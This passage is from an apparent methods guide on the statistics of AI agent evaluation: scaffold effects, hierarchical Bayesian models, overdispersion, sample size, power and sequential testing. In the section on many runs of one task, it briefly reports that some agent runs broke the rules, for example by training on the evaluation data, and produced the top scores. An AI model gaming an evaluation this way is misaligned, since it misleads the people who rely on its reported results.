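The formula for models treats the tested scaffolds as random draws from a larger population, but developers often build a scaffold for one benchmark. The leaderboard typically pairs a general-purpose scaffold with a specialized one, and 11 of its 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. This deliberate contrast may overstate how much scaffolds usually differ, while pairing two scaffolds with similar designs would understate it.

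The combinations of models and scaffolds aren't random either. The USACO leaderboard has results for 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. These results provide almost no evidence on whether the best scaffold differs between models, and the benchmark's reliability of 0.375 depends largely on the prior. The evidence from Online-Mind2Web is better, since ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold on a fixed set of tasks.

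*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that scaffolds matter so much for model rankings. It describes an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold, with no interaction. Ge and colleagues used this equation to predict the results of model-scaffold combinations that it had not been fitted to. For a randomly chosen successful run and failed run on SWE-bench Verified, the equation gives the successful run the higher probability of success 93% of the time, compared with 95% for an equation fitted to all the data, including those combinations.

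Both findings can be right. Ge and colleagues already reached 85% using only each task's average success rate, so most of the predictive accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In the pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues, tasks and benchmarks account for about 60% of the variation on the log-odds scale, lasting differences between models for 3%, and combinations of model and scaffold for 2%. That 2% hardly matters when predicting single results, but it is two-thirds the size of the 3% that determines the ranking of models. Ge and colleagues also warn that the simple sum may stop working as companies train more models together with their own scaffolds.

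That trend also means that an average over scaffolds may be the wrong quantity to estimate. Someone who buys access to a model will normally use it in a scaffold that suits it rather than one picked at random, so it is more useful to them to compare models that are each in their best available scaffold. The evaluator would then need to choose each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and compare the resulting agents on another.

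## Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model starts from the same equation as a mixed model and adds a prior for every unknown quantity, including the variances. The analyst can use the joint posterior to calculate the probability of almost any statement about the agents and tasks. The model also improves the estimate for each task by using results from the other tasks.

### Partial pooling

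Suppose a developer wants to know A's true lead on each of the ten tasks, perhaps to find tasks where B is better. On task 4, A succeeded five times and B once, a lead of 0.80, but with only ten runs, much of that lead may be due to luck. The developer could assume that A's lead is 0.20 on every task, but the results make that unlikely. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the observed values are noisier.

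If the true leads and the noise are both roughly normal, the pooled estimate for task i is

$$\hat\delta_i=\bar d+w\,(d_i-\bar d),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_w^2/T},$$

where d_i is the observed lead, d̄ is the average lead, σ_D² is the variance of the true lead between tasks and σ_w² is the sum of the two agents' variances between runs. In the example, σ_D² is 0.104 and σ_w²/T is 0.038, so w is 0.73. Each estimate keeps 73% of its distance from the average.

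| Task | Observed lead of A | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

B's advantage on task 8 shrinks from 40 points to 24, and the probability that B is really better there falls from 98% to 92%. With one run per task, w would be 0.35, so the shrinkage would be much stronger. With 50 runs, w would be 0.96, and pooling would hardly matter.

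The ten pooled leads still average 0.20. Pooling improves the estimates for individual tasks, but it adds no information about whether A is better in general, because there are still only ten tasks.

The approximation also assumes the same run noise on every task, so it gives A a 5-point lead on tasks 9 and 10, which neither agent ever solved. The full model doesn't need this assumption.

### The full model and its priors

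For agent j on task i, with y successes in T runs, a suitable model is

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{ij}&\sim\text{Binomial}(T,\,p_{ij}),\qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\mu+a_j+u_i+v_{ij},\\
a_j&\sim N(0,\sigma_a^2),\quad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\quad v_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma_v^2),\\
\mu&\sim N(0,1.5^2),\quad \sigma_a,\sigma_u,\sigma_v\sim\text{HalfNormal}(\cdot).
\end{aligned}$$

The binomial part is the likelihood, which gives the probability of the results given the success rates. The normal distributions describe how agents (a), tasks (u) and combinations of the two (v) vary, and produce the partial pooling. The last line contains the priors. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero. The analyst chooses its scale, and the standard deviation has a 5% prior probability of exceeding about twice that scale.

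These scales are in log-odds, so their consequences are hard to see. To make them clearer, the analyst can run a prior predictive check, which means drawing values from the priors, simulating whole evaluations and comparing the results with real ones. For example, a HalfNormal(0.5) prior on the standard deviation of task easiness has a mean of 0.4. At that value, an agent that solves half of its runs on a typical task would have success rates between about 31% and 69% on nearly all tasks. Real agents often succeed every time or never on a given task, and Hardy and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 2.4 within benchmarks, so this prior is too narrow for most agentic evaluations.

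A narrow prior on the standard deviation of task difficulty pulls the estimate down more when there are fewer tasks. Suppose the task difficulties were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 2.4. Under the HalfNormal(0.5) prior, the most probable value of the standard deviation would be 2.3 with 165 tasks and 1.7 with ten.

In response to the common complaint that priors are subjective, Luettgau and colleagues point out that analysts have to state their priors, so others can criticize them. They also argue that a uniform prior is often hard to defend, since evaluators usually know something about how a model from a given family will do on a test of a given difficulty. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, builds some of this knowledge into the structure of its statistical model by pooling the abilities of models within each of four families (Claude, Gemini,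 GPT and GLM). It also estimates how much of the variation in ability lies between families.

### Sampling and checking

No simple formula gives this posterior, so software draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program moves through possible combinations of the unknown values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each sample includes a value for every unknown, so the analyst can get the posterior for A's lead by calculating the lead in each sample.

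Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps that they discard and then 2,000 to 4,000 samples. They look at three main diagnostics:

- R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1.
- The effective sample size estimates how many independent samples the chains are worth, since neighboring samples resemble each other.
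- Divergences are steps at which the numerical calculation broke down. There should be none, or very few.

Divergences are common in hierarchical models because when a standard deviation is close to zero, the effects it governs must be too, and the sampler has trouble moving through such a narrow region. Writing each effect as its standard deviation multiplied by a standard normal variable often solves the problem.

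Good diagnostics show that the program has sampled the posterior properly, but not that the model fits the data. To assess fit, the analyst needs a posterior predictive check, which simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. Luettgau and colleagues mention these checks but leave them out of their worked cases.

Agent A's results show why hierarchical models are useful. If A had the same 62% success rate on every task, it would rarely succeed on all five attempts at a task and very rarely fail all five. Yet A always succeeded on four tasks and always failed on three.

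| Successes in five runs | None | 1 to 4 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks observed | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected with the same rate on every task | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Expected from a beta-binomial distribution | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The last row lets the success rate vary between tasks according to the beta distribution that Bowyer and colleagues used for clustered questions, Beta(κp, κ(1 − p)), where p is the average success rate and κ is the concentration. A large κ makes the distribution of successes close to the ordinary binomial, while a small κ pushes the success rates towards 0 and 1. Agent A's intraclass correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a κ of 0.38.

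Such small values seem to be normal. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fits beta-binomial distributions to the results of 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs each. The two parameters of the beta distribution, α = κp and β = κ(1 − p), were far below 1 throughout. The paper also gives formulas that predict scores over several attempts from these two numbers:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{\alpha+\beta+j},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

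For Agent A, they give a pass^5 of 48% and a pass@5 of 75%, compared with the observed 40% and 70%. With ten tasks, gaps this size don't justify rejecting the distribution.

Analysts can also check each observation against a prediction made from all the others. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) studies such checks and uses beta-binomial data to test whether they can detect a wrongly chosen binomial model. Counts of successes are harder to check than continuous scores because the method has to add randomness, which probably reduces its statistical power.

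### HiBayES and the GAIA results

The agentic case in HiBayES uses 165 GAIA tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 runs from four models: o3-mini (4,664 runs), o1 (4,632), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1,565) and GPT-4.5-preview (789). They varied the reasoning effort of o1 and o3-mini from none to high and ran the other two models without reasoning. They call this a low-data case because they planned only ten runs per task and model, and GPT-4.5-preview averaged fewer than five. However, the number of tasks is several times that of many agentic benchmarks.

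On most tasks the AI models either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues fitted a binomial and a beta-binomial version of the same equation, in which the log-odds of success are the sum of effects for the AI model, the difficulty level, the task and the reasoning effort. The effect of reasoning effort could differ by AI model and difficulty level. The beta-binomial version did better on the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. The researchers recommend the beta-binomial version for agentic evaluations.

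More reasoning helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for its effect on hard tasks included zero. These estimates are better evidence that reasoning effort matters than the paper's formal test, which compared a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort with a binomial model that didn't. The beta-binomial model did better, but the improvement could come from either change. A cleaner test would remove only the reasoning terms from the beta-binomial model.

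The paper also reports that the effect of reasoning did not differ from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Each model had only one level of effort, so the data contain no information about this effect. The estimates are near zero because the prior is centered on zero.

### What the extra variation means

Both of Luettgau and colleagues' equations contain a task effect, although they describe the binomial version as lacking a separate success probability for each task. Differences in task difficulty therefore can't fully explain why the beta-binomial version fits better. The beta distribution gives each combination of model, reasoning effort and task its own success rate. The better fit suggests that success rates vary more across these combinations than the sum of the separate effects allows.

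If repeated runs of one agent on one task are independent and have the same success probability, the number of successes is binomial. It is still binomial if the probability changes at random from run to run, as long as each run gets its own independent draw, because only the average probability then matters. The number of successes can vary more than a binomial count only if several runs share something that affects their chance of success.

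*Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits a beta-binomial distribution, a simple hierarchical model, to the number of girls in families. The probability of a girl averages 48.4% and varies between families with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If every family had the same probability, the standard deviation would be zero and the counts would be binomial. In an agent evaluation, a family corresponds to one agent on one task, and a child to a run.

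For agents, the shared cause can be an agent-by-task interaction or a disturbance that affects a whole batch of runs, such as a slow server or a changed website. One batch per agent and task can't separate the two, but a second batch on another day can, because a disturbance, unlike an interaction, usually wouldn't persist. A disturbance adds uncertainty to any claim. When the claim is about a fixed set of tasks, however, an interaction is a real feature of the agents rather than noise.

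In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added a single concentration parameter to a hierarchical Rasch model. They applied the model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The resulting beta-binomial model fitted both much better than the binomial one. The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. One would expect this if the extra variation is mostly interaction. In the example, leaving the interaction out of the mixed model likewise kept A's lead the same but made its standard error much too small.

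*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) reports a similar analysis in more detail. Ten small or inexpensive AI models searched source code for 95 publicly known security flaws, with four runs per flaw under each of two conditions. The paper compares statistical models by expected log predictive density, which measures how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21. Letting the flaws also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak AI models brought no further gain.

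Their other results suggest that interaction explains at least part of this. Four runs of the strongest model found 65 of the flaws. One run from each of four leading models found 68 on average, even though three of them were weaker, because different models missed different flaws.

In the paper's equation, a small κ means that repeated runs agree more than independent coin flips would. One sentence in the paper describes it as a sign that they agree less, which could mislead a reader who wants to reuse the method.

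### Stability and accuracy

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tests them on question-and-answer benchmarks and on one agentic benchmark with varying amounts of data. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap accounted for it, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

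Whether an estimate is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. In one HiBayES analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all questions is 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, the same as a plain average of the two domain scores. An evaluator who wants the domains to count equally should average over domains instead of questions, with or without a hierarchical model.

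Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy, since an estimate that was always zero would be perfectly stable. Suppose the standard error of a lead is 12 points and the prior is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 7 points. Shrinkage then multiplies the observed lead by about 0.25, so the estimate varies only a quarter as much between repetitions. This reduces the typical error from 12 points to about 5 if the true lead is 5 points, but raises it to 15 if the true lead is 20, because the estimate then averages only 5. The shrunken estimate is more accurate than the observed lead only when the true lead is below about 16 points.

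Testing a model's accuracy requires knowing the true values, as in the coverage simulations in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The clustered Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues passed such a test, but it had an advantage because its prior matched the distribution used to simulate the data.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates how often a language model wrongly accepts or rejects an answer when it judges the same answer several times. Such judgments are correlated, like runs on one task. On a benchmark called VerifyBench, the binomial model's intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's. The binomial intervals contained the true false-acceptance rate in none of the 21 settings, while the beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90%. On a harder version of the benchmark, the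 beta-binomial figure fell to 57%, and most of the misses came from settings that broke one of the model's assumptions. A hierarchical model's intervals can therefore be far more accurate than a simple model's and still be too narrow.

### When the prior decides the result

Priors have the most influence on quantities that the data provide little information about, such as the variation among agents when there are only two. The table uses a normal approximation on the log-odds scale to show how pooling the agents affects A's 20-point lead.

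| Prior for the standard deviation between agents | Estimated lead of A | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 1 point | 64% |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 10 points | 83% |
| HalfNormal(1) | 13 points | 88% |
| No pooling of agents | 20 points | 95% |

Luettgau and colleagues use a scale of 0.5 for the models in the GAIA analysis and 0.1 in a comparison of two models on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. In a ten-task evaluation, a scale of 0.1 would nearly predetermine the conclusion that the agents are equal. With two or three agents, it is better to give each its own wide prior and pool only the tasks.

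Having many questions doesn't make up for having few groups. In the analysis of coding and reasoning questions, the two domain scores have a standard deviation of 1.26 on the log-odds scale. The paper's HalfNormal(0.1) prior for the variation between domains pulls the posterior mode down to about 0.35, so any interval for performance across domains in general would be much too narrow, even with 8,025 questions.

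A simulation by Longjohn and colleagues shows how a prior can determine the conclusion. Two models answer sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both get exactly half of each set right, except that model B gets 115 of the 200. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while the Bayesian interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favor. Longjohn and colleagues call the Bayesian conclusion correct because B's true rate on the smallest set was higher.

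But their priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per set, so the data contribute very little to the result. The priors are centered on an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If both are centered on 50% with the same weight, B's lead shrinks to 0.1 points and the interval includes zero. Swapping the two priors gives an interval that excludes zero in A's favor.

A prior that looks weak can also be strong. For real benchmarks, Longjohn and colleagues give the two parameters of the beta distribution exponential priors with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. Parameter values in the thousands imply that a model has almost the same success rate on every task. Test sets with thousands of items can correct this, but Agent A's 50 runs are too few. The posterior would favor nearly equal success rates on all ten tasks, although A always succeeded on four and always failed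 on three.

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and report how the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the evaluation doesn't contain enough data to answer the question.

Shrinkage can also hide a real exception. Suppose two agents are equally good on 49 of 50 tasks, but A always fails the last one and B always solves it. With five runs per task and the run noise of the example, the simple pooling formula reduces this gap from 100 points to about 37, because it assumes that true leads follow a normal distribution, in which such an extreme task is very unlikely. A developer who looked only at pooled estimates might miss a serious defect. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink the gap less, but the raw results should appear next to the pooled ones with either distribution.

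Some statistical models, such as the item-response model in *OpenGameEval*, require every task to be easier for a more able agent. If A is the more able agent, then under such a model B's better result on task 8 can only be luck. Only the prior keeps the *OpenGameEval* model's difficulty estimates finite for some tasks, and the same would be true of tasks 9 and 10 in the example.

### Deciding from the posterior of the difference

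Luettgau and colleagues recommend comparing two models by their separate 95% intervals. Under their rules, the models differ if the intervals don't overlap, the result is inconclusive if they overlap partly, and the models are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. They present the last rule as an advantage over significance tests.

The rule for equivalence is unsound because less data makes it easier to satisfy. Suppose one agent solves 300 of 500 tasks and another solves 5 of 10, with one run per task. Under uniform priors, the intervals are 56% to 64% and 23% to 77%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the agents count as equivalent under the rule. But the probability that their true success rates are within 5 points of each other is only 22%.

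Once the evaluator has chosen a margin, the posterior for the difference gives the probability that A's lead exceeds it. With a flat prior for A's average lead and the standard uninformative prior for its variance, the posterior is a t distribution centered on 20 points, with a scale equal to the paired t test's standard error and the same degrees of freedom.

| Statement about tasks like these | Posterior probability |
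|---|---|
| A is better by more than 5 points | 88% |
| The agents are within 5 points of each other | 9% |
| B is better by more than 5 points | 3% |

Overall, the probability that A is better is 94%. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.13, since both come from the same calculation and half of 0.13 is about 6%, the probability that A is not better. The 94% makes the decision easier. It is a good reason to pick A if the agents cost the same and a wrong choice is easy to reverse, but it is weak support for publishing the claim that A is better, because readers may rely on that claim for purposes the evaluator doesn't know about. The 94% also depends on the flat prior. Someone who believed beforehand that most new scaffolds bring only small gains should arrive at a lower probability.

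### Does pooling replace corrections for multiple comparisons?

In its summary of HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute says the framework can compare many models "without requiring statistical adjustments". Luettgau and colleagues attribute this to estimating all the parameters at once in a single statistical model. That can't be the whole reason, because a single model with a separate flat prior for each agent would still produce the same false positives as separate tests.

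Any protection comes from the shrinkage. Let w now be the share of the observed variation between agents' scores that is real. If that share is known and all scores are equally noisy, the 95% credible interval for a difference excludes zero only when the observed difference exceeds

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{w}}\ \text{standard errors}.$$

If 90% of the variation is real, the threshold is 2.1, slightly higher than for a single test. It rises to 2.8 at 50% and 6.2 at 10%. Bonferroni's correction for the 45 pairs among ten agents has a threshold of 3.3, regardless of how much of the variation is real. Pooling is therefore stricter than Bonferroni when less than about 36% of the variation is real, and more lenient otherwise.

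This behavior is sensible, but its guarantee differs from that of Bonferroni's method. If the priors and the distribution of abilities are right, on average at most 2.5% of the differences that pass the threshold point in the wrong direction. Bonferroni's method limits the chance of even one false positive, including when all the agents are equal.

The two can disagree badly when the assumed distribution is wrong. Suppose nine of ten agents are equally good and the tenth is better by ten times the standard error of a single score. Because of the outlier, most of the variation in scores is real, so w is about 0.91 and the threshold is 2.05. The analyst would find at least one false difference among the nine equal agents about half the time. Someone who wants to report which agents differ still needs a correction or a distribution that allows for outliers.

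Unlike the usual corrections, pooling reduces the winner's exaggerated score. If ten copies of one agent took the same test, the hierarchical model would estimate little or no variation between them and pull the top score most of the way back to the average. Pooling can only do this for candidates included in the model, so if a developer tries ten scaffolds and enters only the best one, pooling will not correct for that selection.

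## How many tasks and runs are needed

Before running an evaluation, an evaluator can calculate whether it is large enough to answer its question. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference that would matter, the acceptable rate of false positives (usually 5%) and the power (usually 80%). The calculation also requires the variances between tasks and between runs, which have to come from earlier results.

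### The sample-size formula

When two agents attempt the same N tasks T times each, the standard error of the difference is √((σ_D² + σ_w²/T)/N). As before, σ_D² is the variance of A's true lead between tasks, and σ_w² is the sum of the two agents' variances between runs. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all evaluations would fall short by chance. To reduce this share to 20%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for N gives Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference δ:

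$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_w^2/T\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

In the invented example, σ_D² is 0.104 and σ_w² is 0.190. Detecting a 10-point difference between agents like A and B would take the following:

| Runs per task and agent | Tasks needed | Total runs, both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 462 |
| 2 | 157 | 628 |
| 5 | 112 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 97 | 1,940 |
| Unlimited | 82 | Unlimited |

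Because δ is squared, detecting 5 points instead of 10 takes four times as many tasks. Task families also raise the number of tasks needed. If the tasks came in pairs from codebases, as in the earlier variation of the example, the evaluator would need about 220 tasks from 110 codebases, with each task run five times, instead of 112 tasks.

These results depend on the accuracy of the variance estimates, and ten tasks are too few to estimate the variances well. The table gives 112 tasks, but the number required could be anywhere from about 53 to 370. For the variance between runs, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs. Even then, the required number of runs could be about half or twice the calculated number, so it is sensible to add a margin.

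### When extra runs pay

Running each task once always requires the fewest runs in total. If the tasks already exist and only the number of runs is limited, the evaluator should spread the runs over as many tasks as possible.

Repeating tasks makes sense when new ones are expensive. If c_task is the cost of creating a task and c_run is the cost of one run by each agent, the cheapest number of runs per task is

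$$T=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_D^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

Suppose writing a task takes $500 of an expert's time and a pair of runs costs $20. With the example's variances, the best T is about 7. The evaluation would then cost about $66,000, compared with $120,000 for 231 tasks run once.

Sometimes the number of tasks can't be increased. Miller considers a test with 198 questions, on which the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points. Answering 1,980 different questions once each, which takes the same number of answers as ten runs of the original test, would lower it to 4.2 points.

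### The smallest detectable difference

If the size of the evaluation is fixed, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to calculate the smallest difference the evaluation would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the example's ten tasks with five runs each, this is 33 points, or 38 after allowing for the t distribution. With a true lead of 20 points, the chance of a significant result was only about one in three.

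Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated detectable differences for seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used McNemar's exact test, under which a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant. They ran simulations based on how often real agents disagreed to find the true lead that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Smallest significant lead, in points | Detectable true lead, in points |
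|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart, so no two agents could differ significantly. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the top agent cost $171 to run and scored 14.6 points more than one that cost $34, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A buyer can't tell from these 48 tasks whether the more expensive agent is better.

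Comparing rates of rare failures takes far more data. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the test has only 23% power. Those prompts may still be enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's rate, which is easier than comparing two models.

### Required runs when the tasks are fixed

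Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for SWE-bench Verified, but included only the noise between runs. Each agent needs 2(2.8σ/δ)² runs through the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's score between runs. The table gives the results for the lowest, median and highest values of σ they measured.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
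|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, the 9 runs per agent needed for a 2-point difference amount to 4,500 attempts at individual tasks. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula assumes σ is known. An evaluator who estimates σ from two scores per agent needs an observed difference of 4.3 standard errors, rather than 1.96, for significance.

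The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies only to differences on those tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, unlimited runs on all 500 would be enough to detect a difference of 4 points but not 2, given the example's σ_D². Detecting a 2-point difference would require the standard deviation of the true difference across tasks to be below 16 points, which is more likely for two versions of one agent than for unrelated agents.

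When the claim is only about a fixed set of tasks, using a smaller set doesn't reduce the total number of attempts. With 50 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 88 runs per agent. That is 4,400 attempts per agent, almost the same as before.

### Many runs on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used only one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. After the comparison described earlier, they replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in three of the scaffolds and ran each new agent 52 times. The average score rose by 0.0091, slightly less than the typical standard deviation between runs, 0.0104. Detecting an upgrade of this size would take about 21 runs with each model. With one run each, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time.

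Distinguishing agents that share a model but use different scaffolds would take more runs. The widest gap between scaffolds was 0.0067 with the larger model, which requires about 39 runs per agent to detect, and 0.0039 with the smaller one, which requires about 113.

The study covers one task, one dataset and a few scaffolds, so these numbers are not general requirements. The researchers also chose the widest gaps after seeing the results, so the required numbers are probably too low. The numbers also depend on the year of the flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the same programs to flights from 2007 instead of 2006, the gain from the larger model shrank to 0.0027, and detecting it would have taken about 82 runs.

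Someone who only wants a good program needs far fewer runs. With the agents from the original comparison, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. Three attempts cost three times as much as one, while the larger model cost about fifteen times as much at list prices. But the user has to reject attempts that break the rules before choosing the best. Ten of the 312 original runs broke the rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

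### Low power exaggerates significant results

Significant leads can greatly overstate the true lead, as in the earlier ten-task calculation, and this also happens with more tasks if the power is low. Suppose A's true lead over B is 10 points and an evaluator runs each agent once on each of 50 tasks, with the example's variances. The standard error is 7.7 points, so the power is only 26%. The significant differences average about 20 points, twice the true lead.

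The exaggeration depends only on the power, if the estimates are normally distributed:

| Power | Average size of significant differences, relative to the true one | Share of significant results that favor the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 50% | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 20% | 2.3 times | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |

A large, significant lead in a tiny evaluation is therefore less impressive than it looks. It is also a bad basis for planning the next evaluation, because a sample size calculated from an exaggerated difference will be too small.

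### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs and testing again after a p-value of 0.08 raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test, because each test can produce a significant result by chance and the evaluator stops as soon as one does. If two agents are equally good, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten, and 25% with 20. It approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps adding runs and testing indefinitely.

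A confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size is also not valid if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops when it looks right. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, starts from this problem.

The simplest solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold. With five looks, requiring a p-value below 0.01 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%. If the looks are equally spaced, a looser threshold of about 0.016 is enough, because successive tests share most of their data.

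With other methods, the developer can decide after every run whether to stop. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts one of them, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to check whether a change has made an agent worse. Suppose an agent used to solve 80% of its tasks and the developer wants to detect a fall to 60%. The developer runs it on one randomly drawn task after another and tracks how many times as probable the results so far are at 60% as at 80%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each success by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the fall, the developer reports a fall when the ratio reaches 16 and no fall when it drops to 0.21. Four failures in a row at the start would end the test, as would six successes. On average, the test takes roughly 15 to 20 runs, compared with about 29 for a fixed-size test with the same risks.

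A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, built so that all of them contain the true value in at least 95% of evaluations. The evaluator can stop at any point, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) apply this idea to language models.

The second of these papers also discusses a related approach, testing by betting. A bettor starts with $1 and, each time the agents disagree on a task, bets half the current money at even odds that A is the one that succeeded. If A is no better than B, the game is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore significant evidence for A at the 5% level, whenever it happens. Because the betting test allows stopping at any time, it needs at least eight disagreements in a row in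 A's favor, while an ordinary one-sided test planned for a fixed number of disagreements needs only five.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough, whatever the result is. By default, the software calculates a 97% credible interval and stops the evaluation when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten runs each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the results of the shortened evaluations differed from those of the full ones by 0.6 points on average. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so that the evaluation doesn't stop before a rare success can appear. The nine tests didn't trigger this safeguard, but Pilditch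 tested it separately.

Those tests used exam-style questions and writing assignments, and a small agentic benchmark would behave differently. With 50 tasks that vary as much as Agent A's, the 97% interval for success on similar tasks would still be about 26 points wide after unlimited runs, so it could never reach a width of 5 points. The software has a second rule that stops the evaluation when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The estimate may still be imprecise at that point, but more runs would do little to improve it.

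### Choosing agents and tasks on a small budget

An evaluator choosing one of many agents can drop weak candidates early. In successive halving, every candidate gets the same small budget, the worse half drops out, and the process repeats with the survivors. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with recorded results from 34 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Running all of them on every task cost $5,400. Successive halving needed $354 to have an 80% chance of choosing an affordable agent that was not significantly worse than the best affordable one.

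This target is easy to meet on a benchmark that can separate few agents. On SciCode, where no pair differed significantly, any affordable choice counted as correct. With a quarter of the full budget on SWE-bench Verified Mini, successive halving found the top-scoring affordable agent 60.5% of the time, and the agents it chose scored on average 1.4 points below the best. The simulation also assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each run in advance, and the method's advantage was smaller without this knowledge.

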